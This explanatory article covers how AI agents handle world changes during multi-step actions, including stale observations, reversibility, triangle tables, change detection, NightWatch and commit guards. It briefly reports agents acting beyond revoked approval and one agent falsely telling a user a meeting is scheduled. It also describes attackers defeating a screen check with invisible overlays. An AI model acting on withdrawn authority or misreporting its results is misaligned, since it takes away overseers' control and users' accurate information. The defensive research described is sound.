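# What an AI agent should do when the world changes mid-action

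## What can change during an action, and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is a program that observes part of the world, chooses an action and carries it out, usually many times over, in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. It may be a language model that operates websites and databases through software tools, or a learned controller that moves a robot arm. It bases each choice on what it saw moments or minutes earlier, and the world can change in between. Programmers have long dealt with a version of this problem, called "time-of-check to time-of-use", in which a program checks a condition that stops being true before the program relies on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that call software tools.

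While a robot is reaching for a cup, a person might slide the cup ten centimetres to the left. An agent instructed to swap an investor's holding in fund A for fund B might have sold A but not yet bought B when the price of B jumps. Or an agent might be moving a folder to another disk, by copying the files one by one and then deleting the originals, while another program is still editing one of them. If that program saves its work after the agent copies the file but before it deletes the original, the deletion destroys the only copy of the new edit.

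All three are multi-step actions, which have their intended effect only once several steps have succeeded. A plan is the sequence of steps the agent intends to take, and a policy is the rule it uses to pick the next step. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a function from the agent's history (the observations, actions and rewards so far) to a probability for each possible next action. The current state of the world is not an input, so changes since the last observation cannot affect the choice.

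### The gap between observing and acting

The gap between observing and acting matters only where the world can change without the agent. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) calls an agent synchronized when it acts before its surroundings can change, and calls its observations asynchronous when the surroundings may change first. A chess program is synchronized because the board doesn't change while it chooses a move.

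Elsewhere, time goes into computing the action, sending it and carrying it out. A large model takes from a fraction of a second to many seconds to turn an observation into an action, and *DynamicVLA* (2026) points out that objects around a robot keep moving during that time. The instruction may then have to cross a network. Reaching for an object takes another second or two, and processing a large folder takes perhaps ten minutes.

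*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a stale action for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where several seconds often pass between observing and acting. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 otherwise. The agent observes screen o, but the screen has become s′ by the time it sends its action. The action is stale if v(a, o) = 1 and v(a, s′) = 0. An action that was already invalid on o is not stale, because the error came from the agent's choice rather than the delay. The definition tests validity at a single moment, which suits a click. A longer action, such as reaching for an object or copying a folder, would have to remain valid until its last step is done.

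The delay between observation and action does not by itself explain why an action failed. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four events: the world changes, an observation becomes available to the agent, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. They compare two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it vanished. Both took 400 milliseconds from observation to click, and both failed. In one run, the notification vanished after the decision was final, so only faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it vanished before the decision, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a newer screenshot. Agents can also fail by deciding from an old observation when a newer one is available, or by sending the right action too late.

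Many robots have a further source of delay. Their controllers are often vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from one observation. The number of movements the robot carries out before a new chunk takes over is the execution horizon. *DSDyn-VLA* (2026) describes the robot as "blind" to new changes while a chunk runs. If the robot waits for each new chunk, the average age of the observation behind a movement is (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, according to *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where H is the execution horizon and L is the inference time in control steps. For example, if H = 5, each step lasts 50 milliseconds and inference takes 100 milliseconds, then L = 2 and the average age is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. The last movement is based on an image 300 milliseconds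 old. In that time, a cup sliding at 10 centimetres a second travels 3 centimetres, enough to spoil many grasps.

### What changes

In robotics, the obvious thing that can change during an action is the physical scene. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark run in simulation, introduces one of eight events as the robot's hand nears an object: the target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, the lighting changes, the sensor becomes noisy, the visual theme of the scene changes, distracting objects appear, or an obstacle enters the path. The robot may keep executing movements it queued before the event.

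A record, such as the price of fund B, can change without any change on the screen. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built test environments in which a clinic session moves to another location, or an insurer revises a reimbursement limit, after the agent has read the old value. The agent then has a stale observation, one that was true when it looked but is no longer true when it acts. Whether a booking or payment is correct depends on the authoritative state, meaning the actual current record.

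The user's goal can also change, even if nothing else does. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, distinguish additions, revisions and retractions. After the sale of fund A, the investor might add that a tenth of the money should stay in cash, correct fund B to fund C, or withdraw an earlier condition. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the new message never invalidates work the agent has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study the harder case, where the new instruction contradicts a step already taken.

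Changes of permission are easy to overlook because the object of the action may look the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under an approval that its owner then revokes. The software, its destination and its specification are unchanged, so a check on those passes and the deployment goes through without authority. Of the seventeen security advisories for deployed agent products that Santos-Grueiro examined, only five concern approvals that were still accepted after the facts behind them had changed. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action.

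Finally, tools change. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) describes a calendar service that renames the field "attendees" to "guests". An agent that has used the old field still writes "attendees", although its current tool definition lists "guests". The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it stores an event with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

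### Which changes matter, and which ones the agent hears about

An invalidating change makes the planned action wrong or unsafe, while a benign change makes something the agent saw out of date but leaves the action right and safe. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17. If the snapshot now fails validation, the record moves to version 18 and the promotion must not go ahead. If someone instead updates an audit entry, the record also moves to version 18, but the promotion is as safe as before.

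Whether a change is benign or invalidating also depends on the action. In the insurance task of Kadu and colleagues, the correct payment is the claim minus the deductible or the current limit, whichever is smaller. Suppose the claim is $1,200 and the deductible is $200. If the insurer lowers the limit from $1,500 to $1,100, the correct payment is still $1,000. If it lowers the limit to $800, a payment of $1,000 is $200 too much.

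If the camera shifts while a robot is reaching for a cup, the change is benign for that movement, because the cup hasn't moved and the grasp is still aimed at the right spot. But the policy will make its next prediction from an unfamiliar view and may get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that camera and sensor changes were among the most damaging events they tested, along with moving the target or its destination.

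A change can be announced or silent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a server whose set of tools changes notifies the agent's software, which fetches the list again. This helps when a field is renamed, but much less when the meaning of a number changes. In some of the cases that Xu and colleagues tested, priority 1 went from highest to lowest while the tool definition stayed the same, so a newly fetched list would look like the old one.

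Even an announced change must go through several steps to reach the model. Kadu and colleagues log three events separately: the record changes, the application serves a page with the new value, and the model receives that page. They add that receiving the page does not prove the model understood or used the new value.

### Five responses

*Finishing* means carrying out the remaining steps as planned. It is the natural response to a harmless change. If someone dims the lights while the robot is reaching for the cup but the cup has not moved, the robot picks it up. Finishing can also be the least bad response to an unwelcome change, such as when the agent buys B at the higher price because the investor would rather pay more than go without it.

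*Adapting* keeps the goal and changes the remaining steps. When the cup slides to the left, the robot steers its hand to the new position. Before an action is sent, Chen and Wang's controller can keep it, update only an outdated detail such as the click position, or decide afresh. The robot needs only the cup's new coordinates if a grasp is still the right move, but it needs a new plan if the person has put the cup inside a closed cupboard.

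An agent that *pauses* stops, intending to resume, and keeps what it needs to do so. If the folder agent finds that another program has a file open, it can stop copying, keep its list of finished files, and continue once the program closes the file.

To *abort* is to stop for good before the action is complete, whether or not the agent undoes the earlier steps. If the person's hand closes around the cup, the robot withdraws its arm and gives up the grasp. In database texts, aborting includes undoing the earlier steps, so an aborted transaction has no effect on the data. Agents often abort without undoing earlier steps. The trading agent, for example, can give up on buying B and leave the investor in cash.

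*Rolling back* means restoring an earlier state exactly. While the folder agent is still copying and has deleted none of the originals, it can roll back by removing its copies from the new disk. The trading agent can't, because buying A again means paying today's price plus fees. Buying it back would be *compensation*, a new action that makes up for an earlier one that can't be undone exactly.

### Four kinds of step

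Which responses remain open depends on what the agent has already done. Zhai and colleagues sort steps into four classes. Some change nothing in the world. A reversible step has an exact inverse, so that doing the step and then the inverse leaves the world as it was. A compensable step has no inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. For an irreversible step no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. (Their name for steps that change nothing is "idempotent", which usually means only that repeating a step has no further effect. Setting a flag twice is idempotent in that sense and still changes the world.)

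| Kind of step | Cup | Funds | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Taking a camera image | Reading the price of B | Listing the files |
| Restorable | Moving the empty hand forward | Adding B to a watch list | Copying a file to the new disk |
| Compensable | Spilling the coffee | Selling A | Telling colleagues the wrong new location |
| Irreversible | Breaking an heirloom cup | Sending the proceeds to an outsider who will not return them | Deleting the only copy of an edit |

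Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive a limit on any agent, however capable. If an agent has already taken a compensable step that conflicts with a new instruction, no planning can avoid the need to compensate for it. If the conflicting step was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Knowing which class a step belongs to is the harder problem in practice.

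Whether a step can be undone depends on circumstances as much as on the step. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of ticking a box on a form, which is reversible until the form is submitted. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the right to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even then, restoring a saved copy of a file can erase what a colleague has written since, which is the danger in the folder example.

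Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call, using five levels instead of four. In their draft, they labelled 333 as changing nothing, only 31 as exactly restorable, and 115 as in the most severe class, which includes anything delivered to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, about half of the 148 ratings matched the draft and nearly all the rest were more severe, so the count of 31 may be too high.

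### Why halfway can be the worst place to stop

A multi-step action passes through states that nobody wanted for their own sake. Suppose the investor starts with 100 shares of A at $100 each, and B costs $50, so the swap should yield 200 shares of B. Just after the sale, both funds rise by ten percent, as funds with similar holdings often do. If the agent had never started, or had finished before the rise, the investor would now hold $11,000 worth of A or B. Instead, the investor has $10,000 in cash, which now buys only 181 shares of B. If prices had fallen, holding cash would have avoided a loss, but the investor never asked to make that bet.

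Database designers faced the same difficulty with long transactions. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones, with a guarantee that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. Each short transaction commits before the whole series is done, which makes its effects lasting and visible to others. Other users can therefore act on the half-finished state before any compensation runs. A folder halfway through the deletion stage has the same problem, because a program that looks in the old location finds only some of the files and may treat them as the full set.

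Stopping mid-action can be harder for a robot than for a software agent, because software tends to stay as it is when the agent stops. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares computer use with robot use, lists irreversibility and the need to keep pace with physical events among the constraints that a body adds. A robot reaching for a cup can usually stop without doing harm until it touches the cup. Once it has lifted the cup, opening the gripper drops it, and cutting the power may do the same. Before stopping, the robot has to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm, and that may mean carrying the cup to the nearest clear patch of table.

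## How an agent notices a change

An agent cannot watch everything, and most changes around it don't affect what it is doing. A robot fetching a cup can ignore the clock on the wall, but it needs to notice if someone puts a plate where the cup is supposed to go, even if that happens before it has touched the cup.

### Which facts the rest of the plan needs

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute found a systematic way to separate the two for Shakey, a battery-powered robot on wheels that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. For each action, STRIPS had lists of the preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can do it) and of the facts that the action makes true or false. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX derives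 a kernel for each point in the plan. A kernel is a minimal set of facts that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these facts in what they called a triangle table. Here is one for a robot that has to move a cup from spot A to a tray:

| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by reaching | Made true by grasping | Made true by carrying | Made true by releasing |
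|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach to A | Cup at A | | | | |
| 2. Grasp | Cup at A, gripper open | Hand at A | | | |
| 3. Carry to tray | | | Cup in hand | | |
| 4. Release | Tray clear | | Cup in hand | Hand over tray | |
| Goal | | | | | Cup on tray |

The kernel before a step consists of the facts in that step's row and every row below it, except those that that step or a later one will supply. Before the robot carries the cup, the kernel is "cup in hand" and "tray clear". Before it reaches for the cup, the kernel is "cup at A", "gripper open" and "tray clear".

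PLANEX can calculate the same sets backwards from the goal. If K is the set of facts needed after a step, the set needed before it is

(K − facts the step makes true) ∪ the step's preconditions,

provided the step makes nothing in K false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a recent blog post that borrows the title of the 1972 paper, gives this formula under its modern name, goal regression. In the example, K after releasing is just "cup on tray". Releasing supplies that fact and needs three others, so the kernel before releasing is "cup in hand", "hand over tray" and "tray clear".

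Suppose someone dims the lights while the robot is reaching. The lighting appears nowhere in the table, so the robot carries on. If someone instead puts a plate on the tray, "tray clear" becomes false. Only the fourth step needs that condition, but the condition belongs to every kernel before the goal, so the robot can notice the problem before it picks up the cup.

After every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and carries out the step for the first one that is true. If a person hands the cup to the robot, the kernel for the carrying step is true, so the robot skips the reach and the grasp. If the robot fumbles the grasp and the cup is still at A, an earlier kernel is true and the robot tries again. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan, often a short one that gets the robot back to a point where the old plan works.

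Fikes worked through an imagined run in which the robot's map is wrong in several places. The robot has to push three boxes together. It bumps into a box that is missing from the map, photographs it and tries again by another route. It then finds two of the boxes already side by side, so it doesn't push them together. Finally, it finds a door closed and plans a detour through two other doors.

A triangle table specifies which facts to check but not when the robot should go and look, as the closed door shows. "Door open" was in the table from the start, and the door was closed all along. But PLANEX tests facts against the robot's internal model of the rooms, and the robot corrected that model only when it arrived at the door.

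A triangle table also catches only changes that affect its listed preconditions. It would miss the revoked approval that Santos-Grueiro described unless someone had listed the approval as a fact to check. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed basing a general robot-programming language on the idea, but many language-model agents today choose one step at a time and never write down what the later steps depend on.

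### Looking on a schedule or when something happens

Most agents that operate a computer check the screen only at fixed points in a loop. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that the agent usually takes one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and sees nothing in between. Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks with moving or spoken content. In one task, the agent has to count how many reviews in a rotating carousel contain the word "excellent". Other tasks involve notifications that disappear on their own, live dashboards, meetings and simple games.

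Li and Shi also built a remedy that samples the screen about three times a second between steps and attaches up to five changed frames to the next screenshot. It also adds transcripts of any speech, and the agent keeps written notes on what the frames showed. This raised the success rate by as much as 48 percentage points, but the agent still receives the frames and transcripts only at its next step.

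The alternative is to look when an event occurs. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems*, showed that this gives better control of some simple systems. Suppose an error wanders at random, with a variance that grows by 1 every second, and returns to zero whenever a controller acts. If the controller acts once a second, the average squared error is 1/2. If it acts whenever the error reaches 1 in either direction, it still acts once a second on average, but the average squared error is only 1/6 because it doesn't act while the error is small.

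However, something has to keep watching for the event. *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) covers systems that are short of computing power, communication or energy, where it helps to act only when the system needs attention. A common compromise is to run a test that uses few resources at regular intervals and do the more demanding work only when the test finds something.

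An agent faces the same choice after it acts, when it has to wait for the screen to respond. Su and colleagues found that the official scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, pause for between 0 and 10 seconds. In their own runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds and an average of 2.14 seconds to settle, but the slowest 1% of steps took more than 15.8 seconds. A fixed pause long enough for the other 99% would waste an average of more than 13 seconds per step.

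### Detection delay against false alarms

A more sensitive trigger reacts sooner but also goes off more often for nothing. One standard rule for numerical readings is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations until chance is no longer a good explanation for them. With each new reading x_t, it updates a sum

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

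and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, usually half the size of the shift worth detecting, pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed.

Say a robot's camera measures ten times a second how many centimetres the cup is to the left of spot A, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 centimetre, and a shift of 1 centimetre is enough to matter. Then k is 0.5, and 4 is a common choice for h. In this run, someone nudges the cup 1 centimetre to the left just after the fourth reading:

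| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (cm) | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| S (cm) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, about 0.6 seconds after the nudge, although no single reading reached 2 centimetres. (To catch a move to the right as well, the robot runs a second sum on the readings with their signs reversed.)

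If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this setting takes about 8 readings on average to detect a 1-centimetre shift, and gives a false alarm about once every 340 readings, or 34 seconds. A rule that reacts to a single large reading would take about 25 readings at the same false-alarm rate. Doubling the threshold h to 8 roughly doubles the delay, to 1.6 seconds, but false alarms then come only about every half hour. This is because delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The longer delay may still be too long for a robot whose hand is about to close.

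CUSUM can detect that a number has shifted, but not whether the shift matters to the action. This is a serious weakness when an agent works on a screen, where many things move for harmless reasons.

### One more look before the click

The obvious safeguard for an agent that clicks is to look at the screen again just before clicking. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) first measured the time between the screenshot and the resulting action, during which the screen can change. With Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, this gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The average comes from one model and ten tasks, and a faster model would shorten it, but others now quote it as if it were a property of OSWorld.

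Xu's safeguard takes a second screenshot and cancels the click if any of three things has happened: the 160-pixel square around the target looks different, more than 0.2% of the other pixels have changed, or a new window has appeared with a word such as "alert" in its title. This takes less than a tenth of a second. The safeguard cancelled every click in 180 trials in which an attacker put up a false notification or raised a hidden window over the target. It failed almost completely in another 45 trials because the attacker laid an invisible layer over a web page, which changed no pixels. It cancelled nothing in 30 trials without an attacker, but less than 0.04% of the pixels changed in those trials.

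*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that monitors the structure of a web page instead of its pixels. While the agent is reasoning, the browser reports changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If any report arrives before the agent acts, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers ran 14 test cases ten times each. Without the check, the agent acted on an out-of-date page at least once in every case, and with the check it never did. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference, since a warning does not give the agent a newer view of the page.

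Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent. About 0.13 seconds also pass between their check and the click, and the agent can miss a change in that time. To close that gap entirely, the system that holds the record has to check and write in a single step, as a database can.

### NightWatch, a watcher that never stops looking

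A check just before the click happens after the agent has finished reasoning, so it can't save the time the agent spent on an obsolete plan. Su and colleagues built NightWatch, which watches for changes throughout. It aims to prevent actions that are out of date by the time they reach the screen, and screenshots taken before a page has finished loading. It does not change the agent's model or prompt.

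The software captures the screen ten times a second and compares each frame with the one before, ignoring changes smaller than a blinking text cursor. If at least 0.04% of the frame has changed, a small model called NightWatch-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) examines it. The model receives the agent's last screenshot, the current screen and close-ups of the relevant area. It outputs only probabilities in answer to 16 fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared, whether the element the agent is about to click is still there, or whether the page is still loading. It writes no text and chooses no actions. Simple threshold rules then turn these probabilities into three interventions.

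NightWatch interrupts the agent's reasoning if the probability of a new dialog, an error message or a different page reaches 0.5. The agent then drops that reasoning and starts again from the current screen. In one DynaCU-Bench task, the agent had to acknowledge server alarms quickly. About one second after it began reasoning about the first red server, another turned red, and NightWatch restarted the agent in time to deal with the new alarm.

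NightWatch cancels an action just before dispatch if the probability that the target has been removed, changed or covered is at least 0.8, or if a new dialog box has appeared. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then the swatches had rotated. The model estimated a 0.97 probability that the target was gone, so NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have landed on an orange swatch.

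After an action, NightWatch wakes the agent when the screen is ready, instead of making it wait for a fixed time. The screen must have been still for 0.3 seconds, and the model's estimated probability that it has settled must be at least 0.99. The second condition is needed because a page may pause halfway through loading. For the same reason, Su and colleagues labelled a screen in the training data as settled if the recording showed no change in the following second. In a validation test on screens that had not visibly reacted to an action, the 0.99 threshold woke the agent on 183 of 196 final screens and too early at 1 of 201 other moments. A lower threshold would catch more of the final screens but wake the agent too early more often.

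NightWatch uses the same questions for every task, so nobody has to list preconditions, but this also limits the changes it can detect. If the price of fund B changes in a corner of the page while the agent is about to click "Buy", none of the questions that interrupt or void an action covers it. A triangle table that included "price of B below $55" would cover this change. Neither a pixel test nor a model that looks at pixels can detect a change to a record if the screen stays the same, as in the tests by Kadu and colleagues.

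### What continuous watching gained

Su and colleagues compared NightWatch with a fixed pause, with the extra frames of Li and Shi and with the single check of Xu. They used 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld, and the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no sound. They ran every task three times with each of two agents, one based on a large model (MiMo-V2.6-Flash) and one on a smaller model (Qwen3.8-27B). Each cell gives the large agent's result first:

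| Method | Success on OSWorld-Verified | Seconds per OSWorld task outside reasoning | Success on DynaCU-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | 66.3% / 56.3% | 197 / 190 | 39.5% / 34.7% |
| Extra frames between steps | 63.0% / 56.3% | 266 / 125 | 37.4% / 34.0% |
| One check before each click | 67.3% / 58.7% | 219 / 166 | 33.3% / 32.0% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% / 58.7% | 133 / 112 | 44.2% / 34.7% |

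NightWatch's clearest benefit is saving time. It cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33% for the large agent and 41% for the small one. Total time fell by only 8% and 11%, because most of a task's time goes into reasoning.

The evidence that NightWatch raises success rates is weak. The differences on OSWorld-Verified are within the variation between runs. On DynaCU-Bench, the small agent did no better with NightWatch than with a fixed pause. The large agent succeeded in 65 of 147 runs (44.2%) with NightWatch and 58 (39.5%) with the fixed pause. But when Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed pause in their own controller for a separate comparison, it scored only 33.3%. That 6.2-point difference between two set-ups of the same waiting rule is larger than NightWatch's 4.7-point gain in the main test.

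The figures for stale actions also depend on what counts as stale. On OSWorld-Verified, the share of the large agent's steps with a stale action fell from 17.4% to 8.3%, but this counts any significant change on the screen between screenshot and action, harmless or not. If only changes at the target count, the share fell from 1.2% to 0.8% of the actions that had a target, so few clicks on an ordinary desktop were at risk in the first place. The risk was much greater on DynaCU-Bench, where the share measured this second way rose from 3.6% to 15.9% when the researchers switched off voiding.

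The single check did worse than a fixed pause on DynaCU-Bench with both agents. With the large agent, success on live dashboards fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, because the check cancelled clicks when the figures on the page merely refreshed. Xu's 30 quiet trials could not reveal this false-alarm problem. The large agent also discarded 15 seconds of reasoning per OSWorld task with the single check, compared with 2.5 seconds under NightWatch. The extra frames did not produce the large gains that Li and Shi had reported, but this test left out the sound and the list of page elements that the method normally includes.

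Watching the screen doesn't help an agent that thinks more slowly than the screen changes. On 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the large agent failed every run, with or without NightWatch. It needed about 9 seconds of reasoning per step on these tasks, and by then the notification or game piece it was aiming for had often disappeared. An interrupted agent starts again from a newer screen, but it still needs about 9 seconds to reason.

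### Detecting that a robot policy is failing

A learned robot policy has no list of preconditions to check, and there may be no single target to compare before and after. Engineers can instead monitor the policy for signs that it is about to fail, whether or not anything has changed. Ideally, the monitor would raise an alarm when the robot fumbles a cup that never moved, and not raise one when a cup moves and the robot adjusts.

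One sign of trouble is disagreement between successive predictions. Suppose a policy predicts chunks of eight movements, and the robot carries out four of them before the next chunk takes over. Movements 5 to 8 of the old chunk then cover the same moments as movements 1 to 4 of the new one, and in a familiar, unchanged scene they should roughly match. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector built on this idea. Because there is often more than one good way to reach a cup, a policy might pass an obstacle on the left in one prediction and on the right in the next. The detector therefore draws many samples from the policy each time and compares the two distributions instead of two single chunks.

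A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by repeatedly reaching for the place where the cup used to be. Comparing its successive predictions doesn't reveal this failure, because they agree. To catch it, Agia and colleagues added a slower vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. Together, the two detectors caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

Other detectors use the policy's internal features, the numbers it computes while turning an image into a movement. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a small network on features from successful and failed runs to output a single score for how likely the current run is to fail. They found that failures produce similar patterns in the features across different tasks, so the detector can work on tasks outside its training data. They tested it with three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA,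 π0 and π0-FAST), in simulation and on real robots.

Either kind of score needs a threshold, and a method called conformal prediction can set one from successful runs alone. For example, an engineer records the highest score in each of 39 successful runs and uses the 36th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 40 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 4 in 40, or 10%. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the limit no longer holds if the robot moves to a kitchen unlike the one where the engineer recorded the runs.

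Disagreement between predictions is harder to interpret just after a change. If the cup slides ten centimetres to the left, the new chunk should aim somewhere else, so one large jump may mean that the policy is adapting correctly. A monitor that stops the robot at every jump would prevent it from adapting. Disagreement that persists over several chunks is a better warning. One way to detect it is to run a CUSUM on the disagreement scores, with each score capped so that a single jump cannot trigger it.

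## Checking conditions at the moment an effect is made

A customer-service agent is preparing to refund £80 for a faulty order. It reads the order, which shows no refund, and waits for a supervisor's approval. Meanwhile, a colleague refunds the same order. If the agent then sends its own refund, the customer receives £160. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a similar refund in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* to study the race between the time of check, when the agent reads the order, and the time of use, when the money leaves.

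### Why another look is not enough

The agent could read the order again just before it sends the refund, but the colleague's refund could still arrive in the short gap between the two steps, as with a last look before a click. How much the second read helps depends on how often the record changes. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls in a gap of g seconds is 1 − e^(−λg). For a record that changes once a minute on average, a 10-second gap gives a 15% chance. The 0.13 seconds that Jiang and colleagues measured between their check and the click gives about 0.22%. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 such actions a day would still act on a changed record about 22 times a day. Changes also tend to cluster, since two agents that respond to the same event often write at nearly the same moment.

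Operating systems have had this problem for decades. A program that checks a file by name and then opens it by name may open a different file, because the name may refer to another file by then. The usual fix is to open the file first, then check and use that open file, since the program keeps the same file even if the name changes.

### Locks, and doing without them

A lock closes the gap by keeping everyone else from changing a record until the lock's holder has finished. That works well for a program that needs the record for a millisecond, but an agent that reasons for ten seconds, or waits overnight for an approval, would hold up everyone else who needs to change it.

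*On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposed an alternative for databases. A transaction reads the records it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The system then validates the transaction by checking whether any other transaction that finished in the meantime wrote a record that this one had read. If none did, the system makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the transaction starts again.

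In the simplest version, a transaction validates and writes inside a critical section, which is code that only one transaction can run at a time, so no other transaction can write between its check and its write.

The method is called optimistic because it assumes that conflicts are rare. Kung and Robinson consider two processes that each pick one of n records at random. They conflict, and so need a lock, only about once in n transactions. But slow transactions fail more often, because more can change while they run, and one that keeps failing may never finish. Kung and Robinson let such a transaction run once while no other transaction can write. They assumed that very long transactions would be rare, but an agent that waits for approvals runs them routinely.

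Compare-and-swap applies the same idea to a single value. In one indivisible step, it stores a new value only if the current one equals an expected value. The refund agent's write becomes "set *refunded* to yes, provided it is still no". If the colleague has already set it to yes, the write changes nothing and the agent learns that it failed. The check would miss a value that changed and then changed back, so many systems compare a version number that only goes up. In 7,000 trials, Lyu and colleagues had two programs send such an update to the same record at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded each time.

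### Conditional requests on the web

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a form of compare-and-swap. When a server sends a file or record, it can attach a label for the current version, called an ETag. A client that wants to change the record sends this label back in the If-Match header. If the label is out of date, the server rejects the change with error 412. The HTTP specification that Fielding edited in 2014 describes this as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work.

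After a 412, the client has to fetch the record again, reapply its change to the new version and send it with the new label. According to http.dev's *If-Match*, repeating the original request fails every time. A related header, If-None-Match with an asterisk, lets a request create a file only if none exists under that name. An agent that copies a folder to a web server could use it to avoid overwriting someone else's file.

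However, a server may ignore these headers. The standard states that a server "MUST" evaluate If-Match, but Thomson (2025), writing on the mailing list of the group that maintains HTTP, explained that this applies only to servers that choose to support the condition, and that most resources don't. An agent can therefore send a condition and get a success message even though the server never checked the condition. A client can also leave out If-Match where a record requires it. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, part of a programming standard for the Welsh health service, requires the server to reject such a change with error 428.

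An ETag also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's action. *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a draft by Jurkovikj that is not yet a standard, proposes a second label that tracks a record's logical state instead of one representation of it. But an order's logical state still includes details that don't affect the refund, such as the customer's name.

### Three commit guards

A commit guard is a check that the system makes together with the write, and that blocks the write if its condition fails. Zheng and colleagues compare three of them:

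- The any-change guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked.
- The version guard blocks it if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- The condition guard ignores version numbers and tests the facts that make the action safe.

In their snapshot example, where the agent last saw the record at version 17, the condition guard tests that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion and that the data are intact. Here is how each guard treats three possible changes:

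| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit entry; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. In a database, each guard is a short condition in the update command, such as "where version = 17" or "where validation = passed and promoted = false".

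### What the guards blocked

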